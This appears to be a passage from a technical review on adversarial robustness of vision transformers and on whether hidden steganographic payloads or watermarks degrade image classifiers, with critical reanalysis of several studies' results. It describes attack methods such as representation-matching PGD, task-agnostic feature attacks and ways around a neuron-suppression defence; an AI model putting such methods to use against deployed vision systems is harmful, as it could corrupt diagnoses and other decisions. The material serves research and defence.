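A shift that is small in the first layer can grow. If each layer enlarged it by 30% relative to the token, it would be 23 times as large after twelve layers. Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, measured how such shifts change through the layers of a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. They took five images from each of 100 classes and gave each a randomly chosen target image. They then altered each image until its final CLS vector resembled its target's, producing 500 pairs of clean and altered images. Like PGD, the attack follows gradients on the pixels, but it aims for a particular vector instead of a wrong label. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) had already demonstrated the attack on several kinds of ViT.

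Islam and colleagues compared the clean and altered images at every layer, using cosine similarity for the tokens. They also scored each neuron, meaning a single number inside a block, by multiplying its activation by its gradient. They counted a neuron as adversarial if it ranked in the top 2% for the altered image but not for the clean one.

| Layers | CLS token | Patch tokens | Adversarial neurons |
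|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Nearly identical | 80–100% have a similarity of at least 0.8 | Few |
| 3–8 | Gradual divergence | MLP outputs diverge first | 30–40% |
| 9–11 | Sharp split from the clean image, rising similarity to the target | Attention outputs diverge strongly | Peak of 60–70%, then a drop in the last layer |

The tokens stayed more similar after the residual connections than at the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. That fits the architecture, because the residual sum still contains the original embedding.

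Early similarity is weaker evidence that the change begins small for the CLS token than for the patch tokens. The CLS token starts as the same vector for every image, so even two unrelated photographs would have similar CLS vectors in the first layers, whereas the patch tokens differ from the start. The late divergence is partly a result of the attack's objective, which is only to match the final vector. Islam and colleagues did not repeat the measurement with random noise or a hidden message of the same size, and the effect of either might fade with depth instead of growing.

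It is also unclear how well hidden the changes were. Islam and colleagues give a limit of 36 on the L2 distance between the images in their attack experiments, but don't say what colour scale they used. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of that size would average about 24 steps out of 255 per colour value, which is enough to see. If they measured the distance after the usual division by the colours' standard deviation, the average would be about five steps.

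### Suppressing the affected neurons

Based on the layer study, Islam and colleagues developed a defence, NeuroShield-ViT, meant to stop the change early. For each pair in a calibration set of clean images and their attacked copies, it finds the neurons that are important for the attacked copy but not for the clean original. It stores a list of these neurons and multiplies their activations by a small factor (0.1 in the main tests) whenever the model classifies an image. The model's weights stay the same, and 50 calibration pairs were enough for the main results.

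In the main result, the defended ViT-B correctly classified 77.8% of attacked images from Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. The attack was the same vector-matching method that had reduced the undefended model's accuracy to zero. Islam and colleagues also tested a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Attack on ViT-B | Imagenette, undefended | Imagenette, defended | 100 classes, undefended | 100 classes, defended |
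|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2 | 84.5 | 88.0 | 85.7 |
| FGSM | 53.6 | 60.0 | 68.0 | 72.3 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 23.4 | 62.2 | 20.2 | 70.3 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 15.6 | 72.3 | 11.7 | 71.3 |
| Vector matching | 0.0 | 77.8 | 0.0 | 71.6 |

Each test set had 200 images, so sampling error alone is about six percentage points either way. Smaller models did worse. On the 100 classes, ViT-S's clean accuracy fell from 81.5% to 71.0%, and its accuracy against vector matching was only 24.0%.

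On Imagenette, accuracy without the defence falls as the attack gets stronger, as expected, but with the defence it unexpectedly rises, from 60.0% under a single step of FGSM to 72.3% under 100 steps of PGD. Taking more steps within the same budget should not make an attack less effective against the model it targets. Most likely, the attacks were tuned to the undefended network, and those that fitted it more precisely worked less well once some neurons had changed. Islam and colleagues mention gradient masking, in which a defence hides useful gradients from the attack, as a possible reason for the weak FGSM results.

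They report no attack by someone who knows the defence. Such an attack looks straightforward, because the list of neurons is fixed and multiplying by 0.1 has a simple gradient. An attacker with the list could run PGD through the modified network as through any other. The 77.8% figure therefore applies only to an attacker who does not know that the model has been changed. The comparison with adversarial training, which scored 8.0% on the same images, is also weak evidence for the defence, because that baseline was trained on only the 200 calibration pairs.

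The evidence for intervening in early layers is somewhat better. Suppressing neurons in layer 0 alone recovered most of the accuracy, while suppressing them only in late layers left it near zero. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) found a similar pattern by injecting noise into a ViT that classified the small images of CIFAR-10. Noise in one of the first three layers consistently gave better performance than noise in later layers. But an attack tuned closely to one network might fail after any early disturbance. Islam and colleagues did not include a control that suppressed the same number of randomly chosen neurons in layer 0, which would show whether the choice of neurons matters.

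*Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) adds ten learned tokens to the input of DINOv2, a ViT trained on unlabeled images. Training adjusts only these tokens, to bring the features of attacked images close to those of clean ones. For the Base model, accuracy on attacked ImageNet images rose from zero to 50.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.4% to 83.1%. The tokens are meant to stay secret, and the tested attacks ignored them, so the results don't show how well the defense works against an attacker who knows the tokens.

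### Giving one image another's representation

Attacks that match one image's internal representation to another's predate the ViT. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes an attack by Sabour and colleagues that searches, within an L-infinity bound, for an image that looks like the source but has a hidden-layer representation similar to that of a chosen target. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) found it easy to construct pairs of images with completely different content but nearly identical representations.

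Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, applied the idea to medical images. Their loss is half the squared distance between the altered image's vector and the target's:

L(x) = ½ ‖f(x) − f(x_target)‖²

Like PGD, the search takes small, clipped steps, but it moves down the gradient of this loss. The main model, MIL-VT, grades retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. The team also tested MedViT, which combines convolutional and transformer layers, on pictures of blood cells and skin lesions.

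| Images | Similarity to original's vector | Similarity to target's vector | PSNR against original (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, APTOS2019 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 42.6 |
| Retina, RFMiD2020 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 43.5 |
| Blood cells | 0.20 | 0.93 | 55.5 |
| Skin lesions | 0.28 | 0.87 | 53.1 |

All four PSNR values are above the 40 dB that Shukri and colleagues used as their threshold for invisible payloads. On APTOS2019, accuracy fell from 81.3% to between 5% and 6%, and about three quarters of the altered images received the target's diagnosis. Raising the perturbation budget from 0.02 to 0.10 made almost no difference, so 0.02, or about five steps per colour value, was already enough. The vectors matched even better for blood cell images, although these differ from one another far more than retinal photographs, whose similarity might make the task easier.

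Shams and colleagues conclude that the representations are not semantically meaningful, but their experiment does not support so broad a claim. It proves that two images with different diagnoses can have nearly the same vector, so closeness in the model's internal space does not guarantee similar content. The search that produced these matches had full access to the model. The experiment does not show that unaltered images are badly organised, and a model that grades 81.3% of them correctly must be detecting something relevant.

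The target can also be text. Some models place pictures and captions in one shared space, and *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) describes how an attacker can align a picture with any chosen text. The error carries over to every later system that uses the shared space, even if that system accepts no text. In *Breaking the Illusion* (2025), for example, PGD increases the cosine similarity between an image and the words "a man in a prison cell". Such perturbations can also work on encoders the attacker did not use.

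Altered images seem to occupy fragile positions. Shams and colleagues found that random noise changed the predicted label of matched images much more readily than that of originals, and they propose this as a test for tampering. However, *Beyond False Stability* (2026) found that weak noise left CLIP's features for attacked images near their wrong position, which could be mistaken for stability. The features moved back towards those of clean images only as the noise grew, up to 48/255. Averaged over eight datasets, accuracy on attacked images then rose sharply, while clean accuracy declined gradually. The result of a noise test therefore depends on the strength of the noise, and an attacker who expects the test can prepare for it with the gradient averaging described earlier.

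### Damage without a target

An attacker who only wants to disrupt a model can push its features in any direction away from their original values. Pulfer and colleagues call this a task-agnostic attack because it uses only the shared image model, not the classifier or other system built on top of it. They ran 50 steps of PGD to reduce the centred cosine similarity between the original and altered features, with a budget of 8/255 and a PSNR of 40 dB. The attack still worked after they saved the altered images as ordinary PNG files, which rounds colour values to whole numbers.

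Attacking the CLS token of the small version of DINOv2 cut its classification accuracy on the PascalVOC photographs from 96.3% to 7.9%, and attacking the patch tokens cut it to 0.1%. Attacking the patch tokens also cut the score for segmentation, which labels every pixel, from 81.4 to 11.6. An attack designed for segmentation alone lowered classification accuracy only to 40.6%. PaliGemma, which writes captions by passing image features to a language model, was also affected. Its score on a standard caption measure dropped from 131.4 to 16.4, although the attack never ran the language model.

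The same small DINOv2 model stayed accurate under ordinary edits, most of them easy to see. Its accuracy was 95.3% after the brightness was doubled and 95.8% after JPEG compression at quality 50. At 40 dB the attack changed colour values by about 2.5 steps on average, far less than doubling the brightness did, so the difference in outcome must come from the direction of the change rather than its size.

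The direction is specific to the model, and attacks computed on one family of image models seldom worked on another. When images were attacked using the public DINOv2, accuracy was only 10.4% for a copy adapted with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to a frozen network, but 92.4% for a copy whose weights had all been retrained. The attack also fails when the image is resized or flipped. These results give little reason to expect the same damage from a change that nobody computed against the model, but they make attacks a considerable concern when the model is public.

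### Stable answers, unstable representations

So far the representation and the answer have changed together, but the representation can also change a lot without changing the answer. A linear classifier chooses class a over class b when the logit gap between them is positive, and a shift Δh in the final vector changes that gap by (w_a − w_b)·Δh. Suppose the gap is 4 and the weight difference w_a − w_b has length 2. A shift of length 10 with a cosine of −0.1 to the weight difference reduces the gap by only 2, so the answer stays the same. A shift of length 3 in the direction exactly opposite to the weight difference reduces the gap by 6 and changes the answer.

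In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) looked for such hidden movement in vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a language model and answer questions about pictures. Their main tests used Qwen3-VL-2B with multiple-choice questions, in four runs of 3,500 images each. Most of their changes to the images were visible, and included shifting, cropping, scaling and rotating the pictures and laying boxes of text over them. They measured how far the representation moved as a percentage of the average distance between unrelated images.

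| Change | Answers that flipped | Movement, as % of distance between unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 6.2% | 4.1 |
| Scaling | 7.9% | 4.8 |
| Rotation | 12.2% | 8.8 |
| Text overlay | 19.2% | 77.7 |

About four in five answers stayed the same after a text overlay, although the representation moved on average 77.7% of the way to that of an unrelated picture. That figure probably exaggerates how much the model's representation of the image changed. It comes from vectors averaged over the words of a freely generated answer, so different wording alone can shift it. It also includes trials in which the answer changed, and it varies widely between images, with a standard deviation of 88.6. When Wani and colleagues read the vector just before the model began to answer, its cosine similarity to the original was 0.866 after a text overlay and 0.989 after translation. This is clearer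 evidence that the representation moves even when the answer stays the same, but the movement is smaller.

All of these vectors come from the last layer of the language model, so they can't show where the shift began. Many overlays were instructions such as "Answer is X", while overlays of random text flipped only 6.4% of answers. This suggests that the language model was responding to the instruction and that the disturbance had little to do with the image encoder. For hidden perturbations, the study's useful lesson is that an unchanged answer is weak evidence of an unchanged representation. Checking that an image keeps its predicted class after a payload is embedded tests only one set of directions in the final vector, and a different classifier on the same features might depend on others.

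### Interference between features

One proposed explanation for why the harmful directions exist starts from superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Features are properties of the input, such as evidence for a particular class, and each corresponds to a direction in the internal space. When features outnumber dimensions, their directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so activating one feature partly activates or suppresses others.

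An attacker could use this. Suppose, for example, that a network stores evidence for four classes in two dimensions, with class 1 pointing opposite to class 3 and class 2 opposite to class 4. The score for class 1 is then its evidence minus the evidence for class 3, and the score for class 2 is its evidence minus the evidence for class 4.

| | Evidence for classes 1, 2, 3, 4 | Score of class 1 | Score of class 2 |
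|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00, 0.75, 0.00, 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Each value changed by 0.10 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.10, 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Class 1 still has the most evidence, but the network now predicts class 2. If there were four dimensions, each class could have its own dimension, and the same change would leave the answer correct.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed in small networks, but the researchers hesitated to say how much of the vulnerability superposition explains in practice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) extends the argument to deeper networks. A model can learn thresholds that suppress small amounts of interference, but these work only while the total interference stays bounded. An attacker can combine many small contributions to exceed a threshold, and the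 effect compounds across layers.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea more directly. They derived that, in a linear toy network, the best L2-limited perturbation for moving an input from class j to class k is proportional to Wᵀ(w_k − w_j), where W is the matrix that compresses the input and w_j and w_k are the directions of the two classes. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, compared with zero for random directions. None of 1,000 attacks succeeded when the compressed layer had as many dimensions as there were classes. The toy networks also suggest why attacks sometimes transfer between models. When correlations in the data forced separately trained networks into nearly the same arrangement of features, 98% of attacks transferred,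 compared with 5% when the arrangement was free to vary.

Stevinson and colleagues trained ViTs on small images, with a narrow layer just before the classifier. For each successful attack, they compared how the perturbation changed the class scores with the pattern expected from the overlap between class directions. They left out the original and target classes, whose scores have to change for the attack to succeed. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between the actual and expected changes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

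The strongest of these correlations comes from a badly constrained model. With two dimensions, the ViT classified only 58.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 89.3% with ten. Geometry may also explain part of the high correlation, because both patterns depend on the same ten class directions and have little room to differ when those directions all lie in a plane. The lowest correlation, 0.16, accounts for under 3% of the variation, even though it is an average over successful attacks. An attack on a ViT therefore does not require overlap between class directions. The team also says that their evidence establishes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

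A further experiment removed the narrow layer and increased weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. As the penalty grew, the number of dimensions the model effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Interference can therefore appear without a built-in bottleneck, though it was slight at the weakest penalty. ViT-B/16 must represent 1,000 ImageNet classes in 768 dimensions, so some overlap between classes is unavoidable, but nobody has shown that this overlap accounts for the model's failures.

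The main ViT tests covered only the classifier, where each class direction can be read directly from the weights. The divergence that Islam and colleagues measured begins many layers earlier, among features that have no labels. Finding those features requires tools such as sparse autoencoders, which break an internal vector into a few active features. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to models trained on corrupted images. Stevinson and colleagues have only preliminary results of this kind, so interference is a demonstrated mechanism in small or constrained networks but still a hypothesis for the middle layers of a full-sized ViT.

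## What hidden data not aimed at the model does to it

The arithmetic in the previous section suggests that a hidden message or ownership mark not optimized against a ViT should move its tokens far less than an attack of the same size. It could still lower the model's accuracy, and only experiments can show by how much. Few researchers have run such experiments, mostly on CNNs, and the most direct test on ViTs has serious flaws.

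### The most direct test

Shukri and colleagues compared two transformers (ViT-B/16 and the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP) and two CNNs (ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B4) on clean and stego images. They used the LSB and DCT payloads described earlier and payloads from a trained encoder-decoder network.

| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on stego images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 87% | 85% | 2 |
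| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 86% | 84% | 2 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 88% | 84% | 4 |
| ResNet-50 | 85% | 78% | 7 |

The table pools the three hiding methods, so it doesn't show which one caused the damage. This matters because payloads that meet the team's 40 dB threshold can still differ widely in energy.

The hidden data mostly caused ResNet-50 to misclassify images that it had previously classified correctly but with low confidence. In one example, its confidence that a picture showed a bird fell from 55% to 30%, and the label changed. Images that it had classified with 99% confidence usually kept their labels, and its confidence fell to about 95%. Any mild disturbance, including plain noise, would produce this pattern.

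Shukri and colleagues also compared the two transformers' attention maps for clean and stego images and found a correlation above 0.85. Without a reference value, it is hard to tell whether this is high. Two unrelated photographs with the main object in the middle might also give similar maps.

Across the experiments, larger feature shifts went with larger losses in accuracy, with a correlation of −0.54 between the size of the shift and the change in accuracy. The number of data points is unclear. If there was one per model, there were only four, and four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers give a correlation at least that strong 46% of the time. The shifts were also plain L2 distances, which are on different scales for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 because their final vectors have 2,048 and 768 entries.

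The last measurement, an attempt to detect stego images from the models' outputs, produced AUC values of 0.51 to 0.61. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen stego image a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing. Shukri and colleagues take the low values as proof that steganalysis is inadequate. But steganalysis normally works on pixels, where some detectors find hidden data almost every time. A simpler explanation, that the payloads barely changed the models' outputs, fits the low values just as well.

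### Conflicting results and a significance check

The accuracy table is inconsistent with other parts of the paper. In the abstract, Shukri and colleagues name CLIP and EfficientNet as the robust models, although EfficientNet lost twice as much accuracy as ViT-B/16 in the table. The conclusion reports no loss for CLIP or EfficientNet, and changes of −2% for ViT and −3% for ResNet, although ResNet lost seven points in the table. The sentence that gives the ViT and ResNet changes describes them as both "adverse accuracy drops" and "baffling performance improvements".

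The paper also describes its test data in two ways. In one description, the data is CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, and the team fine-tuned all four models on it for 50 epochs. In the other, the team selected 1,000 images from a custom collection labeled "clean" and "stego". Those labels don't identify what a picture shows, so they can't be used to compute object-recognition accuracy. CIFAR-10 doesn't fit well either, because a ViT-B/16 with the same pretraining normally reaches about 98% or more after fine-tuning on it, well above 87%.

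McNemar's test assesses whether a two-point drop could be due to chance. One passage reports p < 0.01 from this test for the two CNNs and weaker evidence for the transformers, while another reports p < 0.001 for all four models. The test compares a model's two sets of answers to the same images, ignoring images that the model gets right both times or wrong both times. Let b be the number of images that go from right to wrong after embedding, and c the number that go from wrong to right. If the hidden data makes no difference, each change is equally likely to go in either direction.

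The 1,000 images were balanced between clean and stego, which suggests 500 pairs. A two-point drop is then a net loss of 10 images, so b − c = 10. The strongest possible evidence comes when b is 10 and c is 0:

p = 2 × (½)¹⁰ ≈ 0.00195

So an exact two-sided test on 500 pairs can't give p < 0.001 for ViT-B/16 or CLIP. A one-sided test could give p = 0.00098, but only if no image improved. Any improvements weaken the evidence. The two-sided p is 0.041 with b = 15 and c = 5, and 0.099 with b = 20 and c = 10.

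On all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the same two-point drop would mean 200 fewer images classified correctly, and p would be below 0.001 however the changes were split. The stated significance is therefore possible on the full test set but not on the smaller one. McNemar's test doesn't apply if the 500 stego images were not altered copies of the 500 clean ones.

The evidence for a real drop is stronger for ResNet-50. Its seven-point drop is 35 images out of 500, and even the least favourable split gives a p-value of about 0.01, so if the table is right, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. For the ViT, the table supports little more than the conclusion that there was a small loss or none.

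### How enlarging an image changes its payload

All four models received images of 224 by 224 pixels. If Shukri and colleagues hid the data in 32 by 32 pixel CIFAR-10 images and then enlarged them, as their description suggests, the models never received the payload in its original form.

Enlarging a 32-pixel image by a factor of seven stretches every pattern in it. The finest possible pattern, which repeats every two pixels, then repeats every 14, almost the width of a ViT-B/16 patch. Bilinear interpolation, the method used here, also fills the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring values, so scattered single-step changes become soft blotches. For independent random changes, the mean squared error falls to about 45% of its original value. Roughly nine tenths of the remaining error lies in the coarsest 32 by 32 block of DCT coefficients, the same block Shao and colleagues kept to isolate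 the coarse part of an attack.

This undermines one of Shukri and colleagues' explanations for the ViT's smaller loss. They argue that a 16 by 16 patch dilutes a single changed pixel, which makes up only 1/256 of it. But in an enlarged CIFAR-10 image, each patch covers only about five of the original pixels. The experiment probably didn't test whether ViTs ignore fine noise, because enlarging the images made the noise coarser.

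If the custom collection held larger photographs, shrinking them would have averaged neighbouring changes together and weakened the payload instead. Hiding the data after resizing avoids both problems.

### Watermarks and payloads in medical images

Several of the other studies use medical images, since hospitals might want to hide patient records in scans and need to know that this won't affect diagnoses. In *Quantifying the Impact of Watermarking on Deep Learning Accuracy*, Mohammed, Awad and colleagues (2024) evaluated several CNNs on images of brain tumours and cancerous tissue, before and after watermarking the test sets. Accuracy changed by at most 0.15%.

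The watermarks were extremely faint, with a PSNR of 66 to 68 dB. At 66 dB the mean squared error is 0.016, equivalent to changing one value in 61 by a single step. At 40 dB the mean squared error is about 400 times larger. A near-zero effect at 66 dB can therefore coexist with a loss of several points at 40 dB, and neither result represents the effect of "invisible" data in general.

In *Evaluating LSB and MSB Steganography in Retinal Fundus Images*, Faturrahman, Naufal and colleagues (2026) hid random data in 3,200 photographs of the retina, which VGG19, a CNN, then classified as normal or abnormal. Its accuracy on 640 test images was 90.00% without hidden data and between 89.38% and 90.00% with LSB payloads at 60 to 66 dB, a difference of at most four images.

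The team also overwrote the most significant bit of colour values, which changes a value by 128 steps and visibly wrecks the picture. PSNR fell to between 13 and 19 dB, but accuracy stayed within half a point of the original.

Retraining is a more likely reason for this result than VGG19 being robust to severe damage. The team appears to have trained a new classifier for each condition, using images with the same kind of hidden data, so each classifier could adapt. The damage may also have been confined to one part of the picture. Structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares small neighbourhoods of two images and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 when the message filled 10, 20, 30 and 40% of the available places. These scores would be expected if the message filled a solid strip and left the rest unchanged, whereas scattered changes of 128 steps would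 have disrupted nearly every neighbourhood. If the LSB messages also started at the top, the longest would have reached only the first 30 of 224 rows, which in a retinal photograph are largely black border.

The class imbalance also makes problems harder to see, because a model that labeled every image abnormal would have scored 79%. Faturrahman and colleagues mention the imbalance but did no significance tests.

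Eze's doctoral thesis, *A Robust and Reliable Tele-medical data Security and Authentication System* (2020), shows that a faint watermark in training images can do real harm to a classifier. Eze watermarked chest X-rays, trained classifiers on them and tested the classifiers on 202 unmarked X-rays, half from healthy people and half from people with pneumonia. Each classifier was a support vector machine, which looks for the best boundary between two classes, and used a single measure of image texture. The results below are for contrast, which measures how much neighbouring grey levels differ.

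| Maximum watermark strength | Accuracy | Pneumonia cases identified | Healthy people identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.1% | 82.2% | 90.1% |
| 0.7 | 82.2% | 85.1% | 79.2% |
| 2.5 | 73.3% | 92.1% | 54.5% |
| 4.5 | 55.4% | 96.0% | 14.9% |

Nearly all the errors are healthy people classified as having pneumonia. Healthy X-rays had a higher average contrast than pneumonia X-rays (0.099 against 0.066), and in a separate measurement the watermark raised the average in both groups, by 6% and 10%. A classifier that learns from marked images will probably set its contrast boundary too high for unmarked ones, so that many healthy people fall below it. At the greatest watermark strength, the classifier recognised only 15 of the 101 healthy people.

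Classifiers based on entropy, a measure of how varied the grey levels are, lost no accuracy. The same watermark can therefore do no harm or severe harm, depending on which feature the classifier uses. Eze also found that PSNR within image blocks stayed above 40 dB at watermark strengths below 2.6. But accuracy had already fallen by 13 points at 2.5, so Eze concludes that the 40 dB threshold is unreliable for judging diagnostic features.

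These numbers don't carry over to a ViT, which combines hundreds of learned features instead of relying on one, but the mismatch between training and use could. If an archive watermarks its images and a hospital's camera doesn't, a model trained on the archive might learn a decision boundary that is slightly wrong for the hospital's images.

Eze reviews two earlier experiments with mixed results. García-Hernández and colleagues tested two watermarking methods on about 500 breast ultrasound images. Neither harmed classification at suitable settings, but one could change accuracy when the watermark was strong. Another group saw no change in the classification of retinal scans but had only 15 to 45 test images. Even with no new errors in 45 images, the true rate of new errors could be up to about 6%.

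### Traces of compression and cameras

Better-controlled evidence comes from image changes that aren't meant to carry a message. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) examines 47 image models, many of them ViTs. It tests whether a model's final vector reveals how an image was processed or which camera took it, and whether such traces affect what the model recognises.

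For the first question, they processed each training image with a randomly chosen setting, such as one of six levels of JPEG compression. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the setting from the frozen image model's vectors. Guessing would be right 17% of the time for compression and 33% for sharpening or resizing, which had three levels each. The classifier exceeded 80% accuracy on all three with the best models trained on pairs of images and captions, the group that includes CLIP. It was generally least accurate with models trained on images alone without labels, such as DINOv2.

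Cameras are harder to test because people photograph different things with different equipment. Ramos and colleagues therefore covered the central 90% of each photograph, which reduced object recognition to almost random guessing, and used different photographers for the training and test sets. For most of the CLIP-type models, a classifier built on the model could still distinguish smartphones from other cameras with more than 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

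One possible reason this result differs from the detection scores of 0.51 to 0.61 for hidden data is that compression changes images more consistently. It removes the same kinds of detail from every image, so it can push many vectors in the same direction. An encrypted message has different bits in each image, so its effects on the linear patch embedding largely cancel when averaged over many images. To detect the message, a linear classifier would have to rely on features that later layers compute from it, such as a general signal of extra texture. A watermark that repeats one fixed pattern would be easier to detect because it shifts the tokens in the same direction every time.

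Ramos and colleagues also tested whether the traces affect recognition. They classified each test image by the labels of the training images with the most similar vectors, and varied which training images had been processed the same way as the test image.

| Training images with the same processing as the test image | Effect on recognising the content |
|---|---|
| All | Baseline |
| None | Usually slightly below baseline |
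| A random selection | Usually slightly below baseline |
| Only those of the same class | Strong effect in sensitive models, helping recognition |
| Only those of other classes | Strong effect in sensitive models, harming recognition |

JPEG compression had the largest influence, and the choice of interpolation method had almost none. In an example from one of the most sensitive models, four of the ten images nearest to the test image belonged to its class at baseline. That number rose to eight when only images of that class shared the test image's compression, and fell to two when only images of the other classes shared it.

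A trace unrelated to the content thus did little harm, while one that correlated with the classes could outweigh the content. Ordinary robustness tests would have missed most of this because they process all test images differently from all training images. The two extreme arrangements are artificial, since Ramos and colleagues built a separate training set for each test image, but milder versions could easily occur. For instance, a hospital might watermark only the scans from its cancer clinic.

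A further test used 730 pairs of photographs that the team took. Each pair shows the same scene from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the model had to find the other in its pair. A model's accuracy could be nearly perfect when the wrong candidates came from the other type of camera, but fall below 85% when they came from the same type as the given photograph. In those errors, the model chose a different scene taken with the same type of camera over the same scene taken with the other type.

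Ramos and colleagues suspect the training procedure is responsible. Models like DINOv2 learn from heavily cropped and recoloured copies of each image, which teaches them to disregard such differences, whereas CLIP's training doesn't alter images this strongly. The team trained a CLIP-type model with and without strong alterations, and found that they reduced the information about image processing in its vectors. They couldn't confirm the cause in the large published models, because retraining those is too expensive and their training data is often private.

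This is evidence about hidden data only by analogy, because strong compression can be visible, and two cameras differ in their lenses and colours as well as in faint traces. Visible marks can have similar effects. *Mark My Words* (2023) found that, in 20 networks trained on ImageNet, Chinese-character watermarks raised the scores of classes unrelated to text. In GoogLeNet, an older CNN, up to 285 of the 1,000 classes were susceptible.

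### Separating the payload from the noise

Even a certain drop in accuracy wouldn't show that hidden data has any special effect. Shukri and colleagues compared stego images only with clean ones, and random noise of the same energy might have cost just as much. The total loss has two parts:

A_clean − A_stego = (A_clean − A_noise) + (A_noise − A_stego)

Here A is accuracy on each version of the images. The first bracket is the accuracy lost by disturbing the pixels by that amount, and the second is any further loss from the payload. If noise alone lowered the ViT's accuracy from 87% to 85.1%, the payload would account for 0.1 points of the two-point drop.

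An experiment to measure the second bracket would start with photographs already at the size the model needs. The researchers would hide a message in each, save the file without further compression, load it again and check that the receiver can still read the message. That check confirms that the model gets the payload intact. They would then make several other versions of every image:

| Version | What it has in common with the stego image | What a difference in accuracy would suggest |
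|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Total energy | More than the amount of change matters |
| The payload's DCT coefficients with random signs | Energy at each frequency | The arrangement of the change matters |
| The payload from a different photograph | The kind of pattern the hiding method makes | The fit between payload and picture matters |
| The hiding procedure run without a message | Rounding and other side effects | The message itself matters |

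The energies have to match after pixel values are rounded to whole numbers and clipped to between 0 and 255, because rounding can erase or enlarge very weak noise. The test should also include a PGD attack of the same energy. If that attack had no effect on accuracy, the test would be too insensitive to support any conclusion about payloads.

The effect of LSB replacement is probably not measurably different from that of noise, because its scattered changes have little structure beyond the even-odd pattern described earlier. A learned encoder might have a different effect, because it adapts its changes to the edges and textures of each picture, which a classifier also depends on.

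The right comparison is between the stego and noise versions of the same image, again with McNemar's test. If a model is right on one version and wrong on the other for 2% of images, an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference in accuracy at the 5% significance level would require about 6,300 photographs, and the ImageNet validation set has 50,000. Testing several messages per photograph would show how much the result depends on the particular bits. Repeating the test from 35 to 65 dB would connect the medical results at the faint end of that range with the losses reported near 40 dB.

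## Spatial frequency and the case for built-in robustness

In the most direct test on stego images, ViT-B/16 lost two points of accuracy and ResNet-50 lost seven. That test has serious flaws, but an argument about spatial frequency predicts the same ranking:

1. Hidden signals lie mostly in high frequencies, the fine detail that varies from pixel to pixel.
2. ViTs depend little on high frequencies, whereas CNNs depend on them heavily.
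3. ViTs therefore resist hidden signals better than CNNs do.

Both premises are partly true. They support the conclusion somewhat when the hidden data isn't meant to mislead the model, but very little when an attacker can choose which frequencies to change.

### Where hidden signals lie

The first premise fits LSB payloads fairly well. Their energy spreads almost evenly over all frequencies, and most of the frequencies in an image are high. The DCT of a 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 coefficients per colour channel. The lowest-frequency 32 by 32 block contains 1,024 of these, so it receives about 2% of the payload's energy.

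DCT embedding uses the middle frequencies of JPEG's blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. A wave that completes one cycle every eight pixels is among the coarser patterns in such a block, but in the DCT of the whole photograph it is number 56 out of 224, well outside the coarsest 32. A payload that its designer calls middle-frequency can therefore count as high-frequency in another researcher's test.

Learned hiding methods also favour fine detail. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*. They trained an encoder that turns a secret photograph into a perturbation without using the cover, so the sender can add the same perturbation to any picture. The perturbation consisted mostly of high frequencies and changed the cover by about 2.4 steps per colour value on average. The decoder recovered the secret with an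 average error of 3.5 steps.

To find out why, the team replaced the encoder with a fixed rule that divided the secret's colour values by 10, and trained only the decoder. The decoder could restore the secret from this faint copy alone, but not after the team added it to a cover. Photographs have most of their energy in low frequencies, so a faint photograph is hard to separate from its cover, while a fine pattern is easier to pick out. Consistent with this, hiding failed when the cover was random noise, which has plenty of high-frequency content, and the average error rose to 98 steps.

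Zhang and colleagues give the same explanation for universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that make a network misclassify most of the images they are added to. In one test, they combined the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another and classified the hybrid with VGG19, a CNN. People mostly see the low-frequency photograph in such hybrids. In the version where the two components were most evenly matched, VGG19 classified 23.1% of images correctly from the high frequencies alone and 16.1% from the low frequencies alone. For the hybrids, it predicted the class of the high-frequency photograph 16.0% of the time and that of the low-frequency photograph only 0.9% of the time.

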